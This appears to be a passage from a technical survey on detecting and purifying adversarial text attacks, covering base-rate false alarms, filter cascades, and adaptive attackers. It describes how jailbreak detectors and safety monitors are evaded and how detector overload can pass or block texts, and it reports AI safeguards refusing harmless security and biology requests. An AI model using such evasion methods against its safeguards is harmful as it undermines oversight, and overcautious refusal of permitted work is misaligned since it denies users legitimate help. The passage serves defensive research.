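Much of the benefit of purification comes from using several refilled copies of a text instead of one. In a test on 100 IMDb reviews with an ordinary classifier and an ordinary BERT to fill the gaps, accuracy under TextFooler was 10% without purification, 20% with one refilled copy and 72% with several. The special training raised the last two figures to 63% and 86%. In this test, TextFooler could choose from only 12 synonyms per word, instead of the usual 50. In the main test on IMDb, raising the number of synonyms from 12 to 50 cut the purified system's accuracy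 from 81.5% to 51.0%. However, many of the extra synonyms are poor, so some of the resulting texts may have lost their original meaning.

These figures are also harder to achieve than those for DISP or for repair by perturbation, because TextFooler queried the whole defended system during its search. If the refilling undid one word change, TextFooler could try another.

The purified copies often read worse than the attacked text. In one review, the clean text read that oil cannot last forever. A purified copy read "oils production can not last for endless years" and kept several of the attacker's words. The classifier gave this copy the correct label with a probability of about 80%, so the method recovered the label without producing text close to the original.

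Some later methods do not produce restored text. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) treats Li and colleagues' method as the forerunner of DiffuseDef. DiffuseDef adds random noise to the classifier's internal representation of the text, removes it in several steps, then averages the cleaned representations and classifies the result.

### MaskPure and the effect of hiding confidence

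*MaskPure* (Gietz and Kalita, 2024) simplifies this approach. It makes 11 copies of each message, masks 30% of the tokens in each copy, and fills them in using a BERT trained on text from the same source as the messages. A separate, ordinary BERT then classifies the copies. Neither model is trained on adversarial examples. MaskPure processes every message this way because Gietz and Kalita consider it too difficult to tell which ones are adversarial.

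The study compares three ways of combining the copies. In its example, four of five copies favour the first label. Averaging the probabilities gives that label 0.726, counting votes gives it 0.8, and the third method gives 1 to the winning label and 0 to the others. All three return the same label here, but they reveal different amounts of information to an attacker. The table shows accuracy with up to 50 synonyms per word. A dash means the study reports no result.

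| System | News, clean | News, TextFooler | IMDb, clean | IMDb, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT alone, in Li and colleagues' tests | 92.0% | 19.4% | 94.1% | 2.8% |
| Li and colleagues' purification | 90.6% | 34.9% | 93.0% | 51.0% |
| BERT alone, in Gietz and Kalita's tests | 95.9% | 16.5% | 92.7% | 0.9% |
| MaskPure, averaged probabilities | 95.6% | 53.5% | 92.0% | – |
| MaskPure, share of votes | 95.6% | 69.3% | 91.0% | – |
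| MaskPure, winner takes all | 95.6% | 84.0% | 94.0% | 64.0% |

On news items, accuracy under attack rises from 53.5% to 84.0% between the first and last versions of MaskPure, although both mask and refill words in the same way. If the reported confidence stays at 1 until the label flips, TextFooler cannot rank the words. The 30-point gain comes from hiding this information from the attacker and has little to do with restoring words. The version with averaged probabilities better shows how much refilling helps, and it still more than triples BERT's accuracy on altered news. The IMDb tests used only 100 reviews, so the 64% figure has a margin of error of about nine points.

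A simple calculation suggests that the refilling, too, works mostly by disturbing the text. A substitute such as "horrific" is masked in about three of the 11 copies on average, and there is only an 8% chance that it is masked in most of them. If only the copies without "horrific" regained the correct label, a majority vote would rarely be correct. The changes to other words must therefore matter, as they seem to for DISP on long reviews.

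Gietz and Kalita also calculated a guarantee that holds with 95% confidence whatever words the attacker chooses. With 30% of tokens masked, it covers one changed word in a typical news item. Masking 60% extends it to two words but lowers clean accuracy to 94.0%. An attack on a 40-word news item can easily change more than two words.

With averaged probabilities, MaskPure also raised accuracy on news from 37.1% to 68.9% against DeepWordBug, an attack that misspells words. Refilling doesn't depend on whether the attacker's word is a misspelling or a synonym, which partly addresses the survey's criticism of defences built for a single type of attack.

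### Rewriting with a large language model

A large language model can rewrite the whole text in one step, without first blanking out the substitute "horrific". It can therefore use the meaning that "horrific" shares with the word it replaced.

*Adversarial Text Purification* (Moraffah, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3.5 to rewrite news items and film reviews that TextFooler had altered. When TextFooler could choose from up to 50 synonyms per word, the rewriting raised BERT's accuracy from 19.4% to 81.3% on news and from 2.8% to 73.5% on IMDb. However, the main prompt included the correct label and told GPT-3.5 to write a sentence that the classifier would put in that category. A deployed filter wouldn't have the correct label, because the classifier is there to predict it.

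The researchers also tried other prompts on the news items. Without the instruction to aim for the correct category, accuracy was 78%. With a request for a plain paraphrase, which any operator could use, it was 52.7%, the most realistic figure of the three. This is well above Li and colleagues' 34.9% on the same type of attack, but the comparison favours the paraphrase because Moraffah and colleagues rewrote a fixed set of altered texts, whereas the attack on Li and colleagues' system could keep searching until it succeeded.

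Peng, Liu and Wang (2024), in *Genshin*, left the label out of the prompt. They asked GPT-3.5 to restore the original text, gave it some examples of attacked and recovered text, and told it to change nothing if it found no sign of tampering. BERT or RoBERTa then classified the result. The table shows the classifier's accuracy. In the first two kinds of attack, they altered each character or word with a probability of 15%. In the third, they had a language model replace words with synonyms or similar-looking strings.

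| Texts | Attack | Clean | Attacked | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 reviews | random characters | 97.7% | 14.8% | 92.6% |
| SST-2 reviews | random words | 97.7% | 18.4% | 50.4% |
| SST-2 reviews | language model | 97.7% | 19.9% | 93.4% |
| Spam messages | random characters | 87.9% | 34.8% | 87.5% |
| Spam messages | random words | 87.9% | 62.1% | 79.7% |
| Spam messages | language model | 87.9% | 8.2% | 87.5% |

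Peng and colleagues summarise such results as a recovery ratio, the share of the lost accuracy that restoration wins back:

(restored − attacked) / (clean − attacked)

It averages 81.6% over all the tests at this strength, which also included a dataset of emotions. For replaced words alone, it averages about 55% and is 40% on SST-2. The restored accuracy on SST-2 is 50.4%, about what guessing between two labels would give.

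This is because the replacement words were random. If an attacker changes the film review to "The acting is Tuesday and the plot goes nowhere", "Tuesday" gives no information about the original word, "terrible", and a human reader couldn't recover that word either. Such a text fails the condition that readers must still understand it the same way. The language-model attack is more realistic, and GPT-3.5 reversed most of its effect. However, that attack mixed synonyms with look-alike strings, so the results don't show how well Genshin handles synonyms alone.

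Peng and colleagues also measured how close the restored text came to the original, which few other studies do. They divided the edit distance between the two by the length of the longer text. For character attacks on SST-2, the average distance was 0.21 with a bare prompt and 0.08 with the full prompt, or about four characters in the 48-character film review. A prompt without the examples left a slightly larger distance than the full prompt but recovered slightly more labels. When they attacked strings of random words, GPT-3.5 restored almost nothing, and under heavy attacks it introduced new errors.

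Both studies used static attacks, and neither measured how rewriting affects accuracy on clean texts. Both relied on GPT-3.5, which is several generations old. A current model would probably paraphrase more faithfully, but it still couldn't determine the correct original when several are equally likely.

### When a rewrite changes the meaning

None of the studies that rewrote whole texts reports how often human readers found the meaning changed. The published examples show that a rewrite can change the meaning even when the classifier recovers the correct label. One news item said that US consumer prices had dropped as a sharp rise in energy costs reversed. TextFooler replaced "reversed" with "quashed", among other changes. GPT-3.5's rewrite said that prices fell "due to a significant increase in energy costs", the opposite of the original. BERT correctly classified the rewrite as business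 news with a probability of 99.9%, so it counted as a successful restoration.

Such errors do less harm when classifying news by topic than when classifying sentiment, because a business story with its facts reversed is still about business. *ExplainableGuard* (2025) uses a language model to clean a text and explain each change. In one of its examples, the model deleted "unfortunately" from the end of an otherwise favourable text as a likely attack. In another, it treated "hate" in the final sentence as a substitution meant to reverse the sentiment. Both guesses may have been correct, but genuine reviewers can also turn negative in the last sentence. A model that removes every surprising negative word would turn mixed reviews into favourable ones.

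The prompt's wording can add to the problem. *Reformulation is All You Need* (2025) tests paraphrasing, summarising and back-translation by a language model as defences against four attacks. Its back-translation prompt requires a neutral tone, which suits news but could turn "The acting is terrible" into a milder complaint.

Purification can even replace a harmful request with a harmless one. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* describes DiffTextPure, which randomly alters the words of a prompt and then reconstructs them. Its reconstruction model has seen few harmful requests in training, so it may turn one into something more benign. This may be welcome in a chatbot, but a moderation filter that reads only the reconstructed version would then approve the harmful original.

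Restoration can change a message's meaning, but operators can limit the harm by using the restored text only to choose a label. The filter classifies the restored text, while the recipient, or anyone reviewing a flagged message, sees the message as the sender wrote it. A change in meaning then does harm only if it changes the label.

### Restoring flagged texts or every text

DISP and MaskPure process every input, while Dong and colleagues repair only those that a detector flags. Repairing only flagged inputs leaves most clean ones unchanged, but attacks that the detector misses remain misclassified.

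The earlier example of 100 adversarial and 1,000 clean reviews shows the trade-off. The detector flagged 85 of the adversarial reviews and 40 of the clean ones. Suppose restoration recovers the correct label for 80% of adversarial reviews, whether or not the detector would have flagged them, and changes a correct label to an incorrect one for 1% of clean reviews.

| Policy | Attacks with the label recovered | Clean reviews spoiled |
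|---|---|---|
| Restore flagged reviews | 68 | 0.4 |
| Restore every review | 80 | 10 |

Restoring everything corrects 12 more attacks but spoils about 10 more clean reviews, so the two policies perform almost equally well. With only 10 attacks among the 1,000 clean reviews, it would correct about one more attack and still spoil 10 more clean reviews. Restoring everything makes sense when attacks are common, when the detector is weak, or when restoration hardly affects clean text. MaskPure nearly meets the last condition on news, where its clean accuracy was within half a point of BERT's, while Li and colleagues' system lost 1.4 points.

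Repairing only flagged texts also takes less computation than repairing every text. MaskPure runs a model 22 times per text, 11 times to fill the gaps and 11 times to classify the copies. If it processed only the 5% of texts that a detector flagged, the average would be about one extra run per text. Dong and colleagues' back-translation is practical only for flagged texts, because the repair takes two minutes, compared with milliseconds for the check. Large language models also take a lot of computation to run on every message, and in Coalson and colleagues' test, ChatGPT's corrections took longer than the classifier they were meant to protect.

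## False alarms and the cost of checking every input

Attacks are usually much rarer in real traffic than in the earlier example of 100 adversarial and 1,000 clean reviews, so even a detector that rarely flags clean text can be wrong about most of the texts it flags.

### One million inputs

Suppose a service receives a million inputs, and 100 of them are adversarial. A detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate catches 90 attacks. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 clean inputs, or 9,999. Fewer than 1% of its 10,089 flags are correct.

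| False-positive rate | Attacks caught | Clean inputs flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 99,990 | 0.09% |
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

Many of the published results for perturbation detectors use a false-positive rate of about 10%, as in the first row. If π is the share of inputs that are adversarial, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, Bayes' rule gives the last column:

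share of correct flags = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Catching all 100 attacks at a 1% false-positive rate would raise the share of flags that are correct only from 0.89% to 0.99%. If 1% of inputs were adversarial, the share would rise much more, to 48%, without any change to the detector.

The argument comes from Axelsson (1999), *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, about programs that search a computer's activity logs for break-ins. Axelsson imagined a small network that records a million log entries a day, including ten from each of two intrusions. Even if a detector flagged all 20 of those entries and only one harmless entry in 100,000, a third of its alarms would be false. If it flagged one harmless entry in 1,000, about 98% would be false. Axelsson expected security staff to start ignoring such a detector, and cited the old advice to burglars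 to get around alarms during the day, when guards are used to false ones.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies", which delay action until there is more evidence, because acting on every signal is costly and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. Suppose one sender in 10,000 is an attacker who alters every message, and the detector's errors are independent. After one flagged message, the chance that the sender is an attacker is 0.9%. It rises to 45% if the next message is also flagged, and to 99% after a third. But an honest sender who writes in dialect may trigger the detector every time for the same reason, so repeated flags can be much weaker evidence than this calculation suggests.

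### Setting the threshold on clean traffic

An operator who sets the threshold on clean texts needs a large collection of them to reach a low false-positive rate. For a rate of 0.01%, only about one text in 10,000 should score above the threshold, so with a collection of that size, a single unusual text can determine the threshold. With a million texts, about 100 should exceed it, and the actual rate will usually be within about 20% of the target.

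Raw traffic is a poor substitute for clean text for choosing a threshold at such low rates. In the example, the 100 attacks make up 0.01% of the traffic. A threshold that flagged 0.01% of all inputs would flag only 100 texts, so every false alarm would leave one more attack unflagged.

The false-positive rate also changes with the mix of traffic. Suppose a filter flags 0.1% of clean English messages and 20% of clean messages in a language it has rarely seen. If that language grows to 5% of traffic, the overall rate rises to 1.1%, even though the threshold is the same.

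A detector's false-alarm rate can be much higher on new text than on the examples used to set its thresholds. In *SALLIE*, Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026) built a detector for jailbreaks and prompt injections that reads a model's internal states, and set its thresholds to flag at most 0.1% of clean validation examples. On new text, it flagged 0.2%, 0.5% or 6% of clean inputs, depending on which of three small open models it ran on. A perplexity filter with a threshold chosen by the same rule flagged 33%. Most false alarms in the 6% case came from two sources, a set of yes-or-no questions and a set of ordinary instructions. The test was harder than normal traffic because some of the clean texts were counterparts of the prompt injections.

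The rate can also fall in deployment. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, set the thresholds of two filters to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The filters refused 0.073% and 0.038% of real traffic.

An operator can easily see a sudden doubling in the share of flagged texts, but the cause could be a new attack or a new slang word. The simplest way to find out is to read a random sample of the flagged texts, which also provides fresh clean examples for resetting the threshold.

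### Rates that Anthropic has published

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built a filter to detect conversations that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In December 2025, they ran the final version in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. An earlier version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), raised the refusal rate on 5,000 sampled conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals.

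The 0.05% figure counts every flag, correct or not. Almost all the traffic is presumably harmless, so even if every flag had been wrong, the false-positive rate would have been only slightly above 0.05%. In the million-input example, a 0.05% rate would produce 500 false alarms alongside the 90 correct flags.

This rate is about 200 times lower than the 10% false-alarm rate at which researchers often test perturbation detectors, but the tasks differ. Few ordinary conversations resemble instructions for making a weapon, whereas a review in which an attacker has replaced "terrible" with "horrific" looks like many honest reviews.

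Anthropic's *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader check that asks Claude, after each response, whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request. The check has been in use since June 2026. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These rates are measured against the stronger classifier, which also makes mistakes. A 1% false-positive rate would be too high for automatic refusals in a large service, but the check also gives each conversation a priority score, so reviewers can start with the most serious cases.

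### Who receives the false alarms

As with dialect text, a filter with an acceptable average false-positive rate can still raise frequent false alarms on other kinds of text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) tested filters that look for requests for help with cyberattacks. Most were probes, small classifiers that read the internal activations of the model they protect. The researchers also asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model, to classify the prompts. The table shows the false-positive rates on four kinds of harmless text.

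| Filter | Short coding prompts | Very long coding prompts | Security questions | Longer security conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe chosen for further tests | 0.7% | 1.2% | 6.7% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 14.1% | 19.7% |
| Linear probe with a moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 16.8% | 75.4% |
| Probe using the highest-scoring tokens | 1.1% | 82.1% | 6.0% | 9.8% |

The chosen probe flagged about one in fifteen security questions, almost ten times the 0.7% rate for ordinary coding prompts. If security questions made up 1% of traffic and the rest were coding prompts, the overall rate would be 0.76%, which barely reflects the much higher rate for security questions.

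Some of this gap was deliberate. When choosing the probes' thresholds, Kramár and colleagues gave a false alarm on ordinary text 25 times the weight of one on a harmless security question. But Gemini 2.5 Flash had no threshold to adjust and showed an even larger gap, so harmless security questions must also be harder to classify. The figures for longer conversations are rough, since they all match whole numbers out of 61, which suggests a small sample.

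The last row of the table shows how length alone can cause false alarms. The very long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, and a filter that uses the highest score anywhere in a text has more chances to find a misleading one when the text is longer. If each stretch of 1,000 tokens independently had a 0.1% chance of producing a false alarm, a text of 900,000 tokens would have a 59% chance of producing at least one (1 − 0.999⁹⁰⁰). A windowed perplexity filter has the same weakness because it flags a text if any chunk looks strange.

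Users noticed the same kind of imbalance in Claude Fable 5. After Anthropic released it in June 2026, security researchers complained that its filters blocked harmless work. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* quotes one who said it refused even to read a blog post, and relays another's report that asking it to "write secure code" triggered the safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that by September, changes to the safeguards meant some users could see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Without the starting rate, this reduction doesn't show how many false alarms remain.

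Kramár and colleagues sorted prompts by topic and length, not by writer, so their results don't show whether dialect speakers or people writing in a second language receive more false alarms. To estimate a false-positive rate of 1% for one such group to within about a fifth of its value, an operator needs roughly 10,000 clean texts from that group. If the group writes 2% of all messages, a random sample would have to contain about 500,000 messages, and someone would have to identify the group's texts. Collecting texts directly from the group is more practical.

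### What each response costs

In the million-input example with a 1% false-positive rate, rejecting every flagged text stops 90 attacks and blocks 9,999 clean texts, or 111 for each attack stopped. Rejecting them all makes sense only if an attack does more than 111 times as much harm as a wrongly blocked message. A spam filter would rarely meet that condition, since blocking a job offer can do much more harm than letting an advertisement through.

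Restoration harms users only when it changes a right answer to a wrong one. At the rates assumed in the earlier restoration example, it recovers the correct label for 80% of the flagged attacks and makes the label wrong for 1% of the flagged clean texts. That corrects 72 labels and spoils 100, or about 1.4 spoiled for each one corrected. With the same detector and threshold, a false alarm now usually wastes some computation instead of losing a message.

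Having people review the flagged texts shifts the burden to the operator. At one minute each, reviewing 10,089 texts takes 168 hours, and only 90 of them are attacks. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the review takes about three hours.

Dong and colleagues give false alarms as one reason to repair suspicious texts instead of rejecting them. They also argue that a public platform such as Wikipedia should suggest a correction rather than reject an edit on suspicion alone. On average, their detector flagged 21% of clean texts when protecting one type of network and 26% when protecting the other, while detecting 82–83% of attacks. At 21%, it would flag about 210,000 of every million clean texts. Their fastest repair method averages one second per text, so it would take about 58 hours to process them, assuming clean texts take as long as adversarial ones.

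A chatbot can also give a flagged user a weaker service. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Fable 5 hands flagged biology requests to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. At launch, the company blocked almost all biology queries, including many that were very likely harmless, because it thought misuse could be catastrophic. In August 2026 it retrained the filter on more detailed rules about harmless uses, which reduced these handovers by about 85% in its tests. A student asking about cell division loses little when the weaker model answers, but a scientist developing a drug may lose the main reason for using Fable 5.

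### False alarms as an attack

An attacker may want a service to flag their texts. Dong and colleagues warn that rejecting all suspicious inputs makes denial-of-service attacks easy, because an attacker can feed the system adversarial texts. If reviewers can read 1,000 flagged messages a day, an attacker who sends 10,000 misspelled ones will fill their queue for ten days and delay honest users whose messages are also in it.

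The attacker can also get other people's messages flagged. For example, they could post a template for complaining to an airline, with zero-width spaces hidden in the text. Customers who copied the template would send messages that look tampered with, and a filter that rejects such messages would block their complaints. Deleting the invisible characters before classification would prevent this and take very little computation.

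Charging for flagged requests can discourage flooding, but it also charges people who were flagged by mistake. According to an Anthropic help page, the company bills some requests that it blocks before Claude has written anything, to "disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards". It does this only for its filters on biology, on copying Claude's abilities into other models, and on developing advanced language models, where it reports its lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026.

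### Typical and worst delays

A detector delays every text it checks if it needs extra model runs. Azov and colleagues' detector makes one pass through a model without generating text, and took between 217 and 712 milliseconds for a prompt of 1,000 tokens. JailGuard, which generates eight responses to altered copies of the prompt and compares them, took a median of about 12.9 seconds. The tests ran on different systems, so the times are only roughly comparable, but many services could not make every user wait 13 seconds.

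Operators can reduce the average delay by running a fast check on every text and a slow one only on texts that look suspicious. Suppose the fast check takes 5 milliseconds, the slow one takes 900, and 2% of texts need both (these figures are invented). The average delay is 23 milliseconds and the median is 5, but one text in fifty takes 905. An operator who promises that 99% of messages will arrive within 200 milliseconds would break that promise. Sending only 0.5% of texts to the slow check would keep it, although those texts would still take 905 milliseconds.

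The delay gets longer when suspicious texts have to queue. If the service receives 50 texts a second and sends an average of one per second to the expensive check, a single machine running that check is busy 90% of the time. An attacker who adds one suspicious text every five seconds increases total traffic by only 0.4% but raises the machine's load to 108% of capacity, so the queue grows for as long as the attack continues.

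An operator needs a rule for texts whose check does not finish in time. If the system accepts them, an attacker can get a text through by overloading the detector. If it rejects them, the attacker can use the same overload to block honest users. Gu and colleagues list this rule among the factors that determine whether extra computation causes a service failure. Restoring basic characters and accepting the model's first answer may be a reasonable compromise for film reviews, but not for weapons-related requests.

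Some checks can wait until after the response. Zhang and colleagues' self-assessment runs once Claude has replied, so it need not delay the reply but cannot block it either. The assessment takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation and kept the results in memory, and only has to write a few more tokens.

### Combining a cheap check with an expensive one

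A system that passes only suspicious texts from one check to the next is called a cascade. Suppose the first check detects 95% of attacks and flags 5% of clean texts. The second has rates of 90% and 2%, and the system flags a text only if both checks do. If their errors are independent, the combined rates are

detection rate = 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%

false-positive rate = 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1%

Out of a million inputs, the first check sends 50,090 to the second, which then flags about 86 attacks and 1,000 clean texts. The second check alone would catch 90 attacks but flag about 20,000 clean texts, and it would have to run 20 times as often.

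The two checks are independent if the second flags 2% of the clean texts that the first wrongly flagged, the same rate as for clean texts in general. This is unlikely if both checks respond to unusual language. A review in Scots that has a high perplexity may also contain rare words and lie far from the clean texts used to fit an internal-state detector. If the second check flags 20% of the first one's false alarms, the combined false-positive rate is 1% instead of 0.1%, and the million inputs produce 10,000 false alarms.

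If the detectors' errors may be correlated, the combined detection rate can be anywhere between 85% and 90%, and the combined false-positive rate anywhere between 0% and 2%. Correlation can therefore change the detection rate by only a few points, but it can make false alarms 20 times as common as they would be if the errors were independent. An operator has to measure the whole cascade on clean traffic, because its false-positive rate can't be calculated from the separate rates of its parts.

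Dong and colleagues' experiments show that two models can share weaknesses, which makes one less reliable than usual on texts that fooled the other. Their LSTM network misclassified 13% of clean news items, but 54% of items that an attack had altered to fool their other network, TextCNN. On long IMDb reviews, the LSTM misclassified 13% of clean texts and 31% of altered ones.

Cunningham and colleagues found that checks make errors more independently when they use different information. On attempted jailbreaks, the scores of a probe and a separate language model were less correlated than those of two separate language models. When each system was set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, combining the probe with a language model also stopped more attacks than combining the two language models.

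Their deployed filter uses this combination. The probe scores every conversation and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The filter then decides using a weighted average of the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe. It refuses fewer than 1% of the conversations that reach the second stage.

The first check has to use very little compute because it runs on every input. In an earlier version of the cascade, the first stage was a language model about a third the size of the second. It sent only about 10% of traffic onward but still accounted for 77% of the total compute. Replacing it with a probe, which reuses activations the protected model has already computed, cut the whole system's compute by a factor of about eight.

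Kramár and colleagues' cascade accepts prompts with very low probe scores, flags those with very high ones, and sends only those in between to a larger model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the larger model, one setting had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide. Sending more prompts to Flash eventually made the results worse, because Flash then reversed correct classifications by the probe.

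## Attackers who know the detector

Most of the detection rates reported so far come from static evaluations, in which the attacker tries to fool the classifier but ignores the detector. In an adaptive evaluation, the attacker designs each text to fool both. A spammer whose messages stop arriving will change them, so an adaptive evaluation better indicates how long a detector will stay useful.

### What the attacker may know

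Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, distinguish attackers by what they know. A zero-knowledge attacker is unaware of the detector, so the attack is static. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the detector's type and training method, but has neither the trained detector nor its exact training data. A perfect-knowledge attacker has the detector and all its parameters. Someone attacking a live service may know less than the limited-knowledge attacker and learn only from the service's responses, which show the label, perhaps a confidence score, and whether the message got through.

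Frequency-guided substitution, which replaces rare words and checks whether the answer changes, illustrates how each piece of knowledge about a detector helps an attacker. Suppose it replaces only words that occur fewer than 148 times in the training data. An attacker who knows only the method will avoid rare words but has to guess what counts as rare, and may give up usable synonyms to be safe. One who also knows the threshold can use any synonym that occurs at least 148 times. One who knows neither can send variants and learn a little about the threshold from each rejection. An operator who logs flagged messages and acts on them later reveals less, but lets the first ones through.

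### Ten broken image detectors, and what followed

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors of altered images. Six were much less effective than people had believed, even against a strong attack that was not designed to evade them. Attacks tailored to each detector defeated all ten. Five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. One detector, trained on altered handwritten digits, caught 98.5% of attacks that weren't adapted to it. Attacks designed to evade it always succeeded, and the average change to the image was only 10% larger.

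Carlini and Wagner (2017) concluded that properties thought to be intrinsic to adversarial inputs were not. The detectors had learned patterns specific to particular attacks, which an attacker can avoid producing. Rare synonyms and closeness to the decision boundary may be patterns of this kind.

Nine years later, researchers found the same weakness in jailbreak detectors. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) set several detectors to flag 5% of harmless prompts, then attacked them with full knowledge of how they worked. One, HiddenDetect, compares a model's internal state with the state typical of a refusal. Against this detector, 78% of attacks on the open model Llama 2 and 90% on Vicuna both produced a harmful answer and escaped detection. These figures imply detection rates of about 4% and zero, no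 better than flagging prompts at random. The researchers' own detector still caught 85% of the attacks designed against it on Vicuna. That is a good result, but the same researchers designed the attack, and both models date from 2023.

Raina and Gales ran the clearest adaptive test for perturbed text. Their detector checks the classifier's internal features for traces of word substitution. They repeated their attacks, this time rejecting any replacement word that set off the detector. The table shows the share of correctly classified texts that each attack caused the classifier to mislabel.

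| Texts | Attack ignores the detector | Attack avoids the detector |
|---|---|---|
| IMDb reviews | 70% | 19% |
| Tweets, by emotion | 77% | 23% |
| AG News items | 65% | 16% |
| DBpedia encyclopedia entries | 52% | 14% |

The attack succeeded roughly three-quarters less often when it also had to avoid the detector, so this detector held up much better than the image detectors did. One likely reason is that an image attacker can adjust thousands of pixels by tiny amounts to fool the model and the detector at once, while a text attacker has only a short list of synonyms. But the attack was also simple, and a search that planned several replacements together might find texts that this one missed. The attack could also replace up to 40 words in a news item, which can be nearly all of them, so some of the successes may have changed the meaning for a reader.

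### Tramèr's reduction

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the difference in difficulty between detecting an altered text and classifying it correctly is smaller than it looks. Detection looks easier because the detector only has to refuse the text.

Suppose an operator runs a classifier together with a detector, and this system either rejects a text or gives it a label. Let x be a clean review whose correct label is y, and let d(a, b) be the edit distance between texts a and b. The argument needs three premises:

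1. The system accepts x and labels it y.
2. For every text within two edits of x, the system either rejects it or labels it y.
3. Distances add up, so that d(a, c) ≤ d(a, b) + d(b, c). Edit distance always has this property.

An attacker changes x into x̂ with one edit, such as writing "terrlble" for "terrible". If the system accepts x̂, its label is correct by premise 2. If the system rejects x̂, the operator searches all the texts one edit away from x̂ for one the system accepts, and returns that text's label.

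The search always finds something, because x is itself one edit away from x̂ and the system accepts it. It may find another text first, say x′, in which "terrlble" has become "terrlbly". But

d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ 1 + 1 = 2

so premise 2 covers x′ as well. Since the system accepted x′, its label must be y.

A system that may reject texts and is safe against two edits can be turned into a classifier that labels every text correctly after one edit. Tramèr proves this for any distance ε, with the classifier safe up to ε/2, and compares it to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect two errors can correct one. The converse also holds. If a classifier is right on every text within one edit of x, an operator can make the system safe against two edits by rejecting any text that is one edit away from a text the classifier labels differently.

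The search is a form of restoration that replaces the rejected text with a nearby one and uses the nearby text's label. It always recovers the correct label, even when it doesn't recover the original wording. Dong and colleagues' repair method searches in a similar way but has to use a vote, because their detector doesn't satisfy premise 2 and an accepted variant can have the wrong label.

Tramèr used the theorem to check the claims for 14 published image detectors. For 12, the claims implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed. One detector's results implied a classifier with 75% accuracy against changes of a size at which the best known classifier reached 30%. The main explanation is that most of the studies tested fixed attacks and treated the results as if they held for all attacks.

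The same check works on text. RDE, which measures how far a text's features lie from those of clean texts, missed 3.4% of TextFooler attacks on IMDb and flagged 10% of clean reviews. Tramèr adds these rates to the classifier's ordinary error rate, about 6% for BERT on IMDb, and subtracts the total from 100%, which leaves about 81%. If RDE did as well against every attack that replaced as many words as TextFooler does, then some classifier, though possibly a slow one, could label about 81% of reviews correctly under any attack that replaced half as many words. Yoo and colleagues did not claim that RDE does this well against every such attack, and nobody has shown that TextFooler is the worst attack it could face.

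### The limits of the reduction

The search is practical only for very small changes. With an alphabet of 27 characters (the lowercase letters and the space), the 48-character film review has about 2,600 texts one edit away, which a program could check in a reasonable time. There are about three million texts within two edits and three billion within three. TextFooler changes about a sixth of the words, or 33 in a 200-word review, and even half that many changes would be far too many to search. For changes that large, the theorem shows only that a robust classifier exists and gives no usable way to run it.

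Tramèr argues that a strong detection claim should still surprise people. The evidence suggests that a lack of training data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computation does, and the search needs no extra data. He says that this is not settled.

The theorem also concerns the worst case, and its guarantee holds only for texts that meet its premises, which some texts can never do. For example, "The hero is likable" and "The hero is unlikable" are two edits apart and have opposite labels. An attacker can send "The hero is nlikable", which is one edit from both, and no system can tell which review it came from. A system that labels both clean reviews correctly must therefore break premise 2 for each of them.

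Similarity of meaning can't be added up the way edits can. A chain of near-synonyms can lead from praise to blame in a few steps, even if a reader would accept each one. Counting replaced words avoids this problem, but the synonym lists then have to work in both directions. If "horrific" is on the list for "terrible" but "terrible" is not on the list for "horrific", the search can miss the original.

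A detector that fails against worst-case attacks can still be useful, because a bulk spammer may never look for those attacks and may move on to an easier target.

### What it costs to avoid each signal

Running time is the easiest signal for an attacker to avoid, since ordinary word substitution often barely changes it. An operator can pool timings from many messages by one sender, but the attacker can then use more senders.

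An attacker who must avoid a frequency check has fewer synonyms to choose from, which is why attacks became weaker when Mozes and colleagues allowed only words as common as the originals. That restriction is the closest their study comes to an adaptive test. An operator could limit the attacker further by also checking short sequences of words. *Less is More* (2023) reports that word-substitution attacks tend to choose replacements that make a text's word sequences rarer, so an attacker who must avoid this has fewer options. In the earlier example "the same ancient killings", "ancient" is common enough to pass a check on single words, but "ancient killings" is a rare pair.

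BAE chooses substitute words to fit their context and takes no account of detectors, yet in tests by Zhu and colleagues it lowered the AUC of frequency-guided substitution to about 0.71. *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2025) points out that this detection method suits only word-level attacks, so an attacker who knows it is in use can misspell words instead. A dictionary check catches those misspellings with very little computation.

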